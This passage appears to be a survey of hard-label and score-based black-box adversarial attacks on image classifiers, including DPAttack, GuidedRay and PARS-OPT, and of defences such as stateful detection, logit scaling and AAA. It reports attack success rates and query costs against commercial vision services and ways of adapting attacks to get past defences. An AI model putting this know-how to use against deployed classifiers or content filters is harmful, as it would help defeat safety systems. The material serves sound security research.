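| Random noise (normal distribution) | 0.363 | 0.341 | 49.4 |
| Random image of another class | 0.362 | 0.364 | 55.2 |
| RayS | 0.518 | 0.533 | 147.8 |
| ADBA | 0.354 | 0.339 | 114.9 |
| Frequency-based start | 0.078 | 0.069 | 28.9 |

The typical frequency-based starting point is just over the usual budget of 0.05, so for many images the attack is nearly finished before the search begins. The difference between RayS and ADBA is surprising because both start from all ones, but ADBA's figure may include its first comparison.

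It is less clear why the frequency-based start works so well. Liu and colleagues added noise to one wave pattern at a time and recorded how much the classifier's error rose. They argue that networks are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary images. For a vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for the colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness. The networks are most sensitive to brightness, so the explanation fits the transformer better than ResNet-50, the network in the table. Other structured starts also did well, including one made of coloured squares like those in Square Attack, which had an average distance of 0.091. Much of the benefit may come from giving neighbouring pixels the same sign.

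### Keeping the pattern together

The frequency-based start consists of runs of neighbouring values with the same sign. If an attack then splits the image into equal halves and quarters regardless of where the runs begin and end, as RayS and ADBA do, a block can contain both signs that should flip and signs that should not. In the four-pixel example, flipping the third and fourth signs of (1, 1, 1, 1) together leaves the distance at 0.2, because the loss from the third cancels the gain from the fourth. Flipping only the fourth would have reduced the distance to 0.067.

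DPAttack never splits a run. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, an ImageNet image has about 11,000 runs, instead of 150,528 separate values. The attack flips large groups of runs first and then smaller ones, comparing candidates in pairs as ADBA does. If only one candidate in a pair succeeds, DPAttack keeps it and compares it with later ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the start and the search separately, with 500 queries per image and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. For the start, they used DPAttack's full version, which also tries the coloured squares and keeps whichever direction is closer to the boundary.

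| Start | Search | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | Equal blocks | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| DPAttack's start | Equal blocks | 77.0% | 37.0% |
| All ones | Runs | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| DPAttack's start | Runs | 85.5% | 50.5% |

At this budget, neither part helps much without the other. On the adversarially trained network, the new start even makes the attack less effective if the search then cuts through the start's pattern. The search by runs can't help an all-ones start because there is no pattern to follow.

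The paper's theory also treats all these attacks as ways of recovering the gradient's signs. Its first theorem gives how many random sign directions are enough to find one with a given cosine to the gradient. For a small CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives about 15 trillion directions for an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1, which shows why the search needs structure. Further theorems state that searching by runs recovers the signs faster than searching by equal blocks if the gradient's signs form coherent regions and the start is better than chance.

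These theorems explain little about an attack that succeeds in 50 queries, so the experiments are better evidence for the method. The theorems are about recovering all the gradient's signs, and Liu and colleagues count more than 50,000 regions of constant sign in a typical ImageNet gradient. Among the steepest 2% of slopes, which matter most, the regions in convolutional networks average about one value each.

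### How many queries the attacks need now

Liu and colleagues ran their main comparison on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images, untargeted attacks and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. One version of DPAttack uses about 15 queries to choose a block size for each image. The other uses the same size for every image, the one that worked best on average in the tests.

| Attack | 10 queries | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
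|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| RayS | 2.0% | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 0% | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack, fixed block size | 37.0% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 90.0% | 95.5% |
| DPAttack, size chosen per image | – | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% |

Within 50 queries, DPAttack fooled the network on 110 images and ADBA on 45, a gap far too large to be chance. At 1,000 queries, the difference was only eight images. With 5,000 queries, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack all succeeded on every image, so their query counts are directly comparable. The median was 263 for RayS, 102 for ADBA and 39 for DPAttack. DPAttack's average was higher, at 180, because some images remain much harder than others.

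The result also depends on the network. On a vision transformer, DPAttack succeeded on 30.0% of images within 50 queries and ADBA on 17.0%.

HopSkipJump's low figures are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because it was designed to make the perturbation as small as possible over thousands of queries, not to get below a fixed L-infinity limit quickly. Liu and colleagues also tuned its number of random directions per round for small query budgets, since the default of 100 uses up such a budget before the first step. This tuning may have hurt its performance at higher query counts. In an L2 test with a limit of 5, it succeeded on only 10% of images after 5,000 queries, far fewer than in its designers' own test.

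The L2 test included other attacks designed for that norm, such as SurFree and Tangent Attack, which uses a tangent to choose its next step.

| Attack, L2 limit of 5 | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 5.5% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| SurFree | 8.5% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| Tangent Attack | 8.0% | 25.0% | 61.5% |
| DPAttack, size chosen per image | 18.0% | 44.5% | 63.5% |

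DPAttack does much better than Tangent Attack with few queries, but the two are nearly even by 5,000 queries. Even then, both fail on more than a third of the images. The drop to tens of queries therefore applies mostly to the L-infinity norm, where an attack can change every pixel value by the full amount allowed.

Adversarial training removes most of DPAttack's advantage over ADBA and RayS. On an ImageNet network trained to resist L-infinity changes of 8/255, or about 0.03, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries at a limit of 0.05, compared with 45.0% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS. At a limit of 0.03, close to the size of change the network was trained to resist, DPAttack succeeded on 27.0% and ADBA on 26.0%. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, all three attacks succeeded on between 20% and 21% of images.

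### What a surrogate model adds

None of these attacks uses a surrogate model, whose gradient an attacker can compute without querying the target. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) combined a surrogate's gradient with HopSkipJump's estimate of the boundary's normal. With 100 or 250 queries, this attack succeeded about five times as often as the attacks they compared it with.

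Xu and colleagues added surrogates to ray search in an attack called PARS-OPT. The attack uses the gradient of the surrogate's margin with respect to the ray's direction, taken at the point where the ray meets the surrogate's boundary. It uses the margin because the distance to that boundary comes from a binary search, which has no gradient to compute. The margin is zero at the boundary, and if a small turn of the ray makes it positive, the surrogate again gives the correct label at that distance, so its boundary must now be farther away. The gradient of the margin therefore lies along the same line as the gradient of the distance.

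The attack adds this surrogate direction to its random ones and measures how much the distance changes along it on the target model. If the surrogate direction is useless, the measured slope is small and has little effect on the next step, so the attack wastes little more than the queries used to measure it.

A surrogate can help even if it is only slightly similar to the target. According to a formula in the paper, using one query to find the sign for each of 200 random directions gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is typically about 0.03 for a 224 by 224 colour image. If a surrogate's gradient had a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, matching it with random directions would take about 2,400 queries.

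PARS-OPT also uses momentum. It keeps a running vector m of past progress alongside the current direction v, and estimates the gradient at a point between them, (1 − α)v + αm, which is closer to where the search is heading. Xu and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the remaining gap to the smallest distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds. In their experiments on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, both versions of the attack, with and without surrogates, were more query-efficient than 13 earlier attacks.

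Surrogates can mislead an attack when they respond to different features from the target. Liu and colleagues note that surrogate-guided attacks become much weaker if the surrogate is a convolutional network and the target is a transformer, or if the two models were trained on different kinds of images. Using several different surrogates reduces the problem. When designing their frequency-based start, they similarly found that choosing wave patterns by one model's measured sensitivity helped only marginally on that model and did much worse on others, so they used the image's own statistics instead.

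### Why targeted attacks still cost more

In a targeted attack, the ray has to reach one particular class, and most rays never do. *GuidedRay* tested directions made from the signs of the differences between the original and a reference image, checking 200 distances along each. On an ImageNet network, only 0.5% of directions reached the target class when the reference images were chosen at random from other classes, compared with 10.1% when they came from the target class. Even 10.1% is low because keeping only the signs discards how much each pixel differs, so the ray usually misses the reference image itself.

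GuidedRay therefore tries many different directions before refining any of them. To make each direction, it adds noise to a reference image, or rotates, crops or recolours it, and takes the signs of the differences between the result and the original image. It tests each direction with one query. Once a direction reaches the target class, RayS refines it. Variety matters because nearly identical directions tend to fail together. On CIFAR-10, 98% of the most varied sets of 200 directions contained at least one that worked, compared with 73% of the least varied sets.

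The table shows targeted success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images. The L-infinity limit was 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, four times the usual one.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sign-OPT | 1.4% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| GuidedRay, one reference image | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| GuidedRay, 30 reference images | 36.2% | 50.9% | 77.4% |

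In untargeted attacks on the same network, GuidedRay succeeded on 46.7% of images within 500 queries and 93.9% within 5,000, even with a limit of only 0.03. RayS did about equally well, so the elaborate start helps mainly when the attacker needs a particular label.

Finding the first direction seems to be the main obstacle. With one reference image and up to 10,000 queries for this step alone, GuidedRay found a direction that reached the target class for only 42.0% of images, barely more than its final success rate of 40.2%. Ten reference images raised the share to 75.1%, so an attacker with a good collection of pictures has a real advantage.

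DPAttack's frequency-based start doesn't solve this problem. It captures how strong each wave pattern should be but not where its peaks and troughs should lie, and Liu and colleagues suggest that steering an image towards a chosen class may require this missing information. Adversarial training makes targeted attacks harder still. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, GuidedRay reached the target class within a limit of 0.03 on only 5.7% of images after 5,000 queries, and none of the four other attacks tested exceeded 1.3%.

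## What stands in the way of these attacks on a deployed service?

Researchers usually attack a copy of a network on their own computers, where queries cost almost nothing. A commercial service charges for queries, and its operator can keep a record of them. The operator can also hide or distort the scores that guide an attack.

### What the queries cost

In 2018, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for its "not safe for work" filter after a customer's first 2,500. Ilyas and colleagues calculated that an attack with a million queries would cost $2,400 at that price. The table shows what four attacks on ImageNet networks would cost at the same price, based on their median query counts.

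| Attack | Goal | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES with noisy copies, labels only (2018) | Targeted | 2,700,000 | $6,480 |
| NES, top label and its score (2018) | Targeted | 49,624 | $119 |
| NES, all scores (2018) | Targeted | 11,550 | $28 |
| DPAttack, labels only (2026) | Untargeted | 39 | $0.09 |

DPAttack is cheaper partly because untargeted attacks are easier, but targeted attacks have become cheap too. GuidedRay's main test allowed 5,000 queries per image, which would cost $12.

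Time used to be an obstacle as well. Ilyas and colleagues list slow responses and rate limits among the difficulties of attacking commercial systems. At one query per second, an attack that needs 2.7 million queries takes a month, while one that needs 39 takes less than a minute.

### Attacks on commercial services

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues carried out the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, making it label a picture of skiers "dog". This was harder than attacking a laboratory network because the service had several thousand labels but published no list of them. It had not labelled the original photograph "dog". Its labels for the altered picture also included "snow" (84%) and "winter" (67%), so the model still recognised much of the scene. The demonstration used only one picture, so it showed that such an attack was possible but not how often it would work. It also used twice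 the usual L-infinity budget, and Ilyas and colleagues gave no query count.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues ran a larger test on four commercial labelling services, using random photographs from ImageNet. Because the queries were expensive, they compared DPAttack only with ADBA, the strongest earlier attack in their other experiments. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks. The DPAttack figures are for the version that chooses a block size for each image.

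| Service | ADBA, limit 0.05 | DPAttack, limit 0.05 | ADBA, limit 0.1 | DPAttack, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83%; 105 | 100%; 20 | 99%; 70 | 100%; 16 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53%; 28 | 100%; 19 | 68%; 26 | 100%; 16 |
| Tencent | 33%; 26 | 75%; 20 | 56%; 35 | 97%; 16 |
| Baidu | 65%; 26 | 90%; 20 | 80%; 27 | 99%; 16 |

At Clarifai's old price, 20 queries cost about five cents. DPAttack uses around 15 of these to choose the block size, so at the larger limit it usually succeeds almost as soon as the search itself begins. With a fixed block size, it needed a median of 4 queries at that limit on Imagga and 7 on both Google Cloud Vision and Baidu.

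The commercial services look easier to fool than an ordinary ResNet-50, on which DPAttack succeeded within 50 queries for only 55% of images. One possible reason is that the services' labels overlap. If the top label for a photograph of skiers changes from "skiing" to "snow", the new label is still correct. An untargeted success on such a service may therefore be weaker evidence of a real error than one on a network with 1,000 separate classes.

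### Some images cost far more than others

Average query counts hide large differences between images. *BlackboxBench* ran 29 query-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. It repeated the test with five random sets of 1,000 images and the averages hardly changed, so a set of this size is enough to rank attacks. But some images resisted every attack or needed a very large number of queries. The limit for untargeted label-only attacks was 10,000 queries.

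To find out why, the researchers plotted the model's predictions on flat slices through the space of images. The difficult images lay far from the decision boundary, while the easy ones were close to it, often with several other classes nearby. Distance from the boundary is a plausible explanation because label-only attacks succeed by finding a short path to it, though a flat slice shows very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions.

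This matters most to an attacker who needs to fool the classifier with one particular picture. An attacker who can choose among many pictures can give up on the difficult ones, so the median is a better guide than the mean to the number of queries needed.

The number of queries an attack needs also depends on the model. *BlackboxBench* divided each attack's average number of queries by its success rate, so a higher figure means the model is harder to attack. For most attacks, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, scored higher than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception v3 was sometimes just as hard to attack, for instance with Sign-OPT and bandits. In the slices, the harder models had smoother and less fragmented boundaries.

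The most efficient attacks in the benchmark all used surrogate models. CISA did best among label-only attacks and MCG among score-based ones. Before 2022, most new score-based attacks either raised the success rate or reduced the number of queries. The surrogate-assisted attacks were the first to improve both substantially.

### When a query raises an alarm

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a query can have far worse consequences for an attacker if the service flags it as harmful. A simple count of queries ignores this difference. For example, a service that filters banned pictures might charge a fraction of a cent per image but suspend an account that repeatedly uploads banned ones.

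Closing accounts that submit too many flagged pictures changes which attacks are practical. A score-based attack to get a banned picture past the filter starts from a picture that the filter recognises and stops at the first one that it misses, so the filter flags every query except the last. HopSkipJump sends 100 probes from the decision boundary for its first estimate of the normal, and about half of them should be flagged. If the service closes an account after ten flagged pictures, this estimate would use up about five accounts.

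This problem doesn't arise on a general labelling service, where no label an image receives counts as a violation. Tests on commercial labelling services are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to attack a content filter, even when both charge the same price per query.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

A service can also try to detect attacks, since most of them send many slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary customers rarely do. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, trace this kind of defence to 2019 work by Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The 2019 detector uses a neural network to reduce each image to a short list of features, and flags an account that sends too many images with similar features. This doesn't change the classifier's answers, but the service has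 to keep a record of its customers' queries.

Blacklight, a later detector, compares queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the image into short runs of values, and converts each run into a hash, a code that is the same for identical runs. It keeps a random selection of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. Two nearly identical images share many rounded runs and therefore many hashes.

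Liu and colleagues tested the Blacklight detector on a vision transformer, with at most 100 queries per image. It detected every run of HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA, after about 9, 5 and 2 queries respectively, but only just over three quarters of runs of the standard versions of DPAttack. DPAttack fooled the model without detection on 22% to 24.5% of images, needing only 11 to 17 queries on average, which left the detector fewer queries to examine.

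Attackers who know how such detectors work have defeated earlier ones, including Blacklight.

The main cost to ordinary users is false alarms. A security camera that sends a picture every few seconds also produces long runs of similar images. Lee and colleagues use the model's scores to tell the two cases apart. If the score for "cat" goes from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.85 and 0.81 over successive queries, someone may be pushing it down. Scores of 0.90, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.87 look more like chance variation. Their detector works in two steps:

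1. Find runs of at least 15 similar queries by comparing randomly chosen pieces of the images, after rounding that includes a secret random element.
2. Take the score of the first image's predicted class throughout the run, and test whether each score depends on earlier ones.

The second step uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for patterns over time:

Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries in the run, ρₖ is the correlation between scores k queries apart, and the sum covers several values of k. The detector raises an alarm when Q is so large that it would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time. In a preliminary test with this threshold, the detector caught all attack runs of 15 queries and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones.

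In their main test, Lee and colleagues used five attacks: Square Attack, SimBA, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and a variant of HopSkipJump. They took the first 50 queries of each attack and mixed them with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| Dataset | Detector | Attack queries detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% |
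| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, retuned | 67% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two-step detector | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| ImageNet | Blacklight, retuned | 54% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Two-step detector | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. Retuning Blacklight removed these false alarms, but it then missed a third to a half of the attack queries. The two-step detector avoids most of this trade-off.

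The paper defines the false-alarm rate in two ways, and how good a rate of 6% is depends on which one applies. In the description of this test, it is the share of flagged queries that did not belong to an attack. Elsewhere, it is the share of harmless queries that the detector flags. If the second definition applied, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day would have 60,000 false alarms a day.

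The stills in this test were also in random order, which removed any gradual change between them. A separate test used successive stills, and the detector flagged none of those runs. It might still flag a camera filming a sunset, because the scores for those images could drift as steadily as they do in an attack.

The detector's speed is a more serious limitation. On average, the two-step detector needed up to 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 on ImageNet. DPAttack, which Lee and colleagues did not test, often needs fewer queries, so many of its runs would finish before the detector identified them.

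Hiding the scores from customers does not weaken the detector, since the service still has them. The detector caught 98% of the Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet and all of HopSkipJump's, although both attacks use only labels. Lee and colleagues also report that it withstood an attack designed to adapt to detectors. This result is encouraging but limited, because it covers only one adaptive attack.

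### Adding randomness to the answers

A service can make its answers less useful to attackers instead of trying to detect them. The random noise defence, which Zeyu Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds slight noise to every incoming image, which makes small changes in the scores unreliable. The noise also makes the model misclassify some ordinary images. In tests reported in *Dashed Line Defense*, a noise level of 0.02 caused errors on 2.5% to 4.3% of the images that three ImageNet networks had classified correctly.

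*Random Logit Scaling* avoids these errors by changing only the scores. For each query, the service multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number before it converts them to probabilities. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted label does too. The margin, however, can vary enormously. For a model with two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the multiplier has this effect:

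| Multiplier | Probability of the first class | Probability of the second | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An attack may therefore keep a useless change because it happened to get a small multiplier, or reject a good one because it got a large multiplier. The table below gives success rates on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries.

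| Defence | NES | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Input noise, level 0.02 | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% | 2.1% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 0% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% | 0% |

With the widest range, Square Attack's successes took an average of 14 queries, compared with 74 on the undefended network. The attack still works on images that the classifier gets wrong after a few queries, before the search needs reliable scores, so distorting the scores cannot protect them.

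This protection makes the scores less meaningful to customers. The usual measure is calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On a CIFAR-10 network, logit scaling raised calibration error from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrow range and 4.5% with the wide one. The network misclassifies 4.47% of images, so a service that reported complete confidence in every answer would also have a calibration error of about 4.5%. The wide range comes close to doing that, because about 99% of its multipliers are greater than 10, which pushes most top probabilities almost to 1. Much of its protection probably comes from hiding the scores rather than from randomness.

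An attacker who knows about the defense can average the answers to repeated queries, as with any random noise. *Random Logit Scaling* tested this with Square Attack on CIFAR-10, allowing 1,000 rounds. The average query counts for successful attacks are in brackets.

| Defence | One query per image | Ten queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise, level 0.01 | 56.8% (48) | 82.7% (1,829) |
| Input noise, level 0.02 | 57.0% (59) | 74.2% (2,458) |
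| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% (47) | 55.5% (5,164) |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% (10) | 42.5% (362) |

Averaging largely defeats input noise, though the attack then needs far more queries. It helps less against logit scaling, especially with the wide range, because the average of probabilities that are all close to 1 gives the attacker little information. According to the paper, an attacker with enough repeated queries could still remove the effect of the randomness.

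### Scores that mislead the search

Noise can be averaged out, so some defences distort the scores in a fixed way. Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced one called AAA, short for "Adversarial Attack on Attackers", in 2022. It divides the scale of possible margins into intervals and reverses the direction within each one. In the simplest version, with intervals of length τ, the service adjusts its scores so that a true margin L appears as

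2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where ⌊L/τ⌋ is L/τ rounded down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 4 appears as 2, and a true margin of 3 appears as 3. (These are differences between logits, so they can be larger than 1.) An attack that has made progress from 4 to 3 sees the margin rise and discards the change.

An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for higher margins instead of lower ones. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second version, in which the reported margin follows a wave that rises in some places and falls in others. But an attacker can change direction whenever progress stalls. In *Random Logit Scaling*'s test on CIFAR-10, this tactic raised Square Attack's success rate against the wave version from 45.8% to 81.4%. The average number of queries also rose, from 115 to 2,946, so the defence still slowed the attack.

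*Dashed Line Defense* tries to make both directions unreliable. It also uses intervals of length 6, but divides each into narrow bands and alternates between two rules. If b is the start of the interval and s is how far the true margin lies above it, the reported margin is one of these:

- upper rule: b + 1.8 + 0.7s
- lower rule: b + 1.8 − 0.3s

Under the upper rule, the reported margin falls when the true margin falls. Under the lower rule, it rises. With the published settings, the two defences report the following margins:

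| True margin | AAA, simplest version | Dashed-line defence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 |

Suppose an attack has reached a true margin of 4, which appears as 0.6. Every true margin between 4 and 0 appears larger than 0.6, so an attack that accepts only improvements is stuck unless a single change pushes the true margin below zero. Looking for higher margins doesn't reliably help either, because the rule changes every 0.12 units and the attacker can't tell which rule applies.

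The paper tested this on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, using Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. It tried the ordinary attack and three adapted versions. One changed direction when progress stalled, and the other two sometimes accepted a change that seemed to make things worse. The table gives the share of images that each network still classified correctly. "Worst case" is the lowest figure across all four versions.

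| Defence | WideResNet-50, ordinary attack | WideResNet-50, worst case | MaxViT-T, ordinary attack | MaxViT-T, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Input noise, level 0.02 | 53.3% | 53.1% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| AAA, simplest version | 73.4% | 22.2% | 91.9% | 40.6% |
| AAA, wave version | 52.4% | 36.8% | 70.5% | 56.3% |
| Dashed-line defence | 72.3% | 60.9% | 91.0% | 81.4% |

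AAA's simplest version looks best of the four defences against the ordinary attack but is the weakest against an attack adapted to the defence. The dashed-line defence loses much less against adapted attacks. However, its designers chose those attacks, all variants of Square Attack, so someone else may find a better one. The test also left out repeated queries against the input-noise defence, although these had proved effective on CIFAR-10.

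The paper also proves a limit on the ordinary attack's success, even with unlimited queries. For a version that chooses between the two rules at random, the probability of success is at most

p^⌊(τ − c)/c⌋

where p is the chance of the upper rule and c is a limit on how much one step can change the margin. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and c = 1, this is about 3%. In the experiment, the ordinary attack succeeded against that version on 29.8% of WideResNet-50's images. The proof assumes that the original margin is at least 6 and that every step is small. Square Attack's large changes can jump across an interval, so the guarantee probably doesn't cover many of the attacks that matter.

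Gradient confusion, the defence by Javeri and colleagues, calculates a distortion for each image instead of applying a fixed rule to the margin. With at most 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 43.4% for AAA and 47.3% for logit scaling. It reduced SignHunter's success rate from 99.0% to 14.5%. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, AAA did better against the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded 26.7% of the time against AAA and 33.8% against gradient confusion.

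Javeri and colleagues then tried two adapted versions of Square Attack on the vision transformer. One averaged ten model outputs per image, and the other changed direction when progress stalled. The table shows their success rates.

| Defence | Averaging | Changing direction |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, wave version | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

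They conclude that gradient confusion is the most robust because its higher figure, 30.1%, is the lowest of the three. But the ordinary attack reached 33.8% against it, so its worst case in these tests is closer to the 36.2% for logit scaling. Averaging could not work here because gradient confusion involves no randomness.

These defences have different drawbacks. Gradient confusion adds about 15% to the time per query and requires access to the model's gradients. It also distorts the probabilities most, with an average total change of 0.58 on ImageNet, compared with 0.33 for logit scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for slight input noise. The dashed-line defence adds almost no computation but can shift the margin by up to 6 logits. AAA has to adjust the logits step by step for every query, but it can make the scores more accurate. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the calibration error from 2.7% to 2.2%.

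### When the attacker ignores the scores

Logit scaling, the dashed-line defence and gradient confusion all preserve the predicted label, so they do nothing against an attack that uses only labels. The papers on the first two defences state this. An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore switch to a label-only attack, which is simpler than adapting a score-based one.

*Random Logit Scaling* plays down this problem on the grounds that label-only attacks need far more queries. That was a good argument when they needed thousands or millions, but DPAttack now succeeds on 97.5% of images within 1,000 queries on an ordinary ResNet-50. Logit scaling with the wide range held Square Attack to 48.5% on the same type of network with 10,000 queries, but an attacker can switch to a label-only attack. Because these attacks now need so few queries, a service also gains little security by returning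 labels without scores, at least against untargeted attacks.

Input noise is a partial exception because it can change the label of an image near the decision boundary. This could disrupt the binary searches that many label-only attacks rely on. The 2026 comparisons tested input noise only against score-based attacks, so they don't show how much it would help against label-only ones.

Unlike these defences, adversarial training changes the model itself. It moves the decision boundary away from ordinary images, which makes both score-based and label-based attacks harder. On ImageNet, DPAttack succeeded within 1,000 queries about half as often against an adversarially trained network as against the ordinary ResNet-50.

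This protection also doesn't depend on secrecy. A well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 44.0% accuracy against AutoAttack, which consists mostly of white-box attacks. None of the score-based defences has passed a comparable test, and a white-box attacker could bypass them by reading the true scores.

Adversarial training requires the operator to retrain the model on adversarial images, which takes much more computing than ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures. A service can add logit scaling or a detector to an existing model without either drawback. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and it did not stop STROKE.

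## Does a small perturbation guarantee that an image keeps its meaning?

A small norm does not guarantee that a picture still shows what it showed before, although researchers assume it does when they evaluate these attacks. The norm measures only how much the pixel values change, not whether the change falls on the object or the background, or whether it looks like faint noise or a new pen stroke.

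### Small norms and similar pictures

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), shows that a small Lp distance between two pictures does not guarantee that they look alike, and that pictures can look alike without being close in Lp-norm.

An image can look much the same to people even when its pixel values have changed a lot. Slight rotations and shifts are the simplest examples. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) used them to fool networks with pictures that people would call similar to the originals. In two such pictures, one of a dog and one of a horse, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

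Sharif and colleagues tested the second claim in three online studies with 399 people. Each person labelled unaltered images, images altered to fool only a network, or images altered within about the same limit to fool people too. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Pictures and limit | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, about 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
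| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the last column, a team member redrew the digits by hand, and a program searched for changes to the CIFAR-10 images that lowered structural similarity, a measure that compares local patterns instead of single pixels. For the middle column, the program kept structural similarity high on CIFAR-10, so an attack that doesn't do this might make the images harder to recognise.

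These limits are large. An L-infinity norm of 0.1 is more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. Sharif and colleagues stress that their result concerns what a norm limit permits, and that published attacks may still produce changes that preserve an image's meaning.

Other measures of image similarity have the same problem as the norm. Sharif and colleagues found a structural similarity of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures, including distances computed inside a neural network, with the smallest changes that people notice, and none matched well.

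### When the permitted region contains another class

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out what this means for defences. All the images within the perturbation budget of an original x form a region around it, called a ball. The standard test counts a classifier as robust at x if it gives the correct label for x everywhere in the ball. Now let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that turns x into a recognisable image of another class:

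ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : x + δ has a true label, and it differs from that of x }

If the budget is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains an image whose true label differs from that of x. A classifier that gives the same label throughout the ball must be wrong about that image, yet the standard test counts the unchanged label as a success for the defence. Tramèr and colleagues use the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an image whose true label has changed but whose label from the model has not.

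A smaller budget avoids this error but allows others. Suppose the nearest image of another class is at distance 10 from a photograph, and a noisy copy at distance 15 still shows the original object. A model robust only up to 8 may misclassify the noisy copy, while one robust up to 15 must misclassify the image at 10. In one of the paper's ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19, and random noise with the same norm is imperceptible.

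The conflict would disappear if a distance measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it and one labelled example per class could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, illustrates the problem with two simple models. One gives the same answer for every image, so no perturbation can change it, but the model is useless. The other turns every pixel of a handwritten digit black or white before classifying it. Most pixels are already close to black or white, so this step removes moderate changes. But it can also remove grey strokes that turn a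 1 into a 4, in which case the model still classifies the image as a 1.

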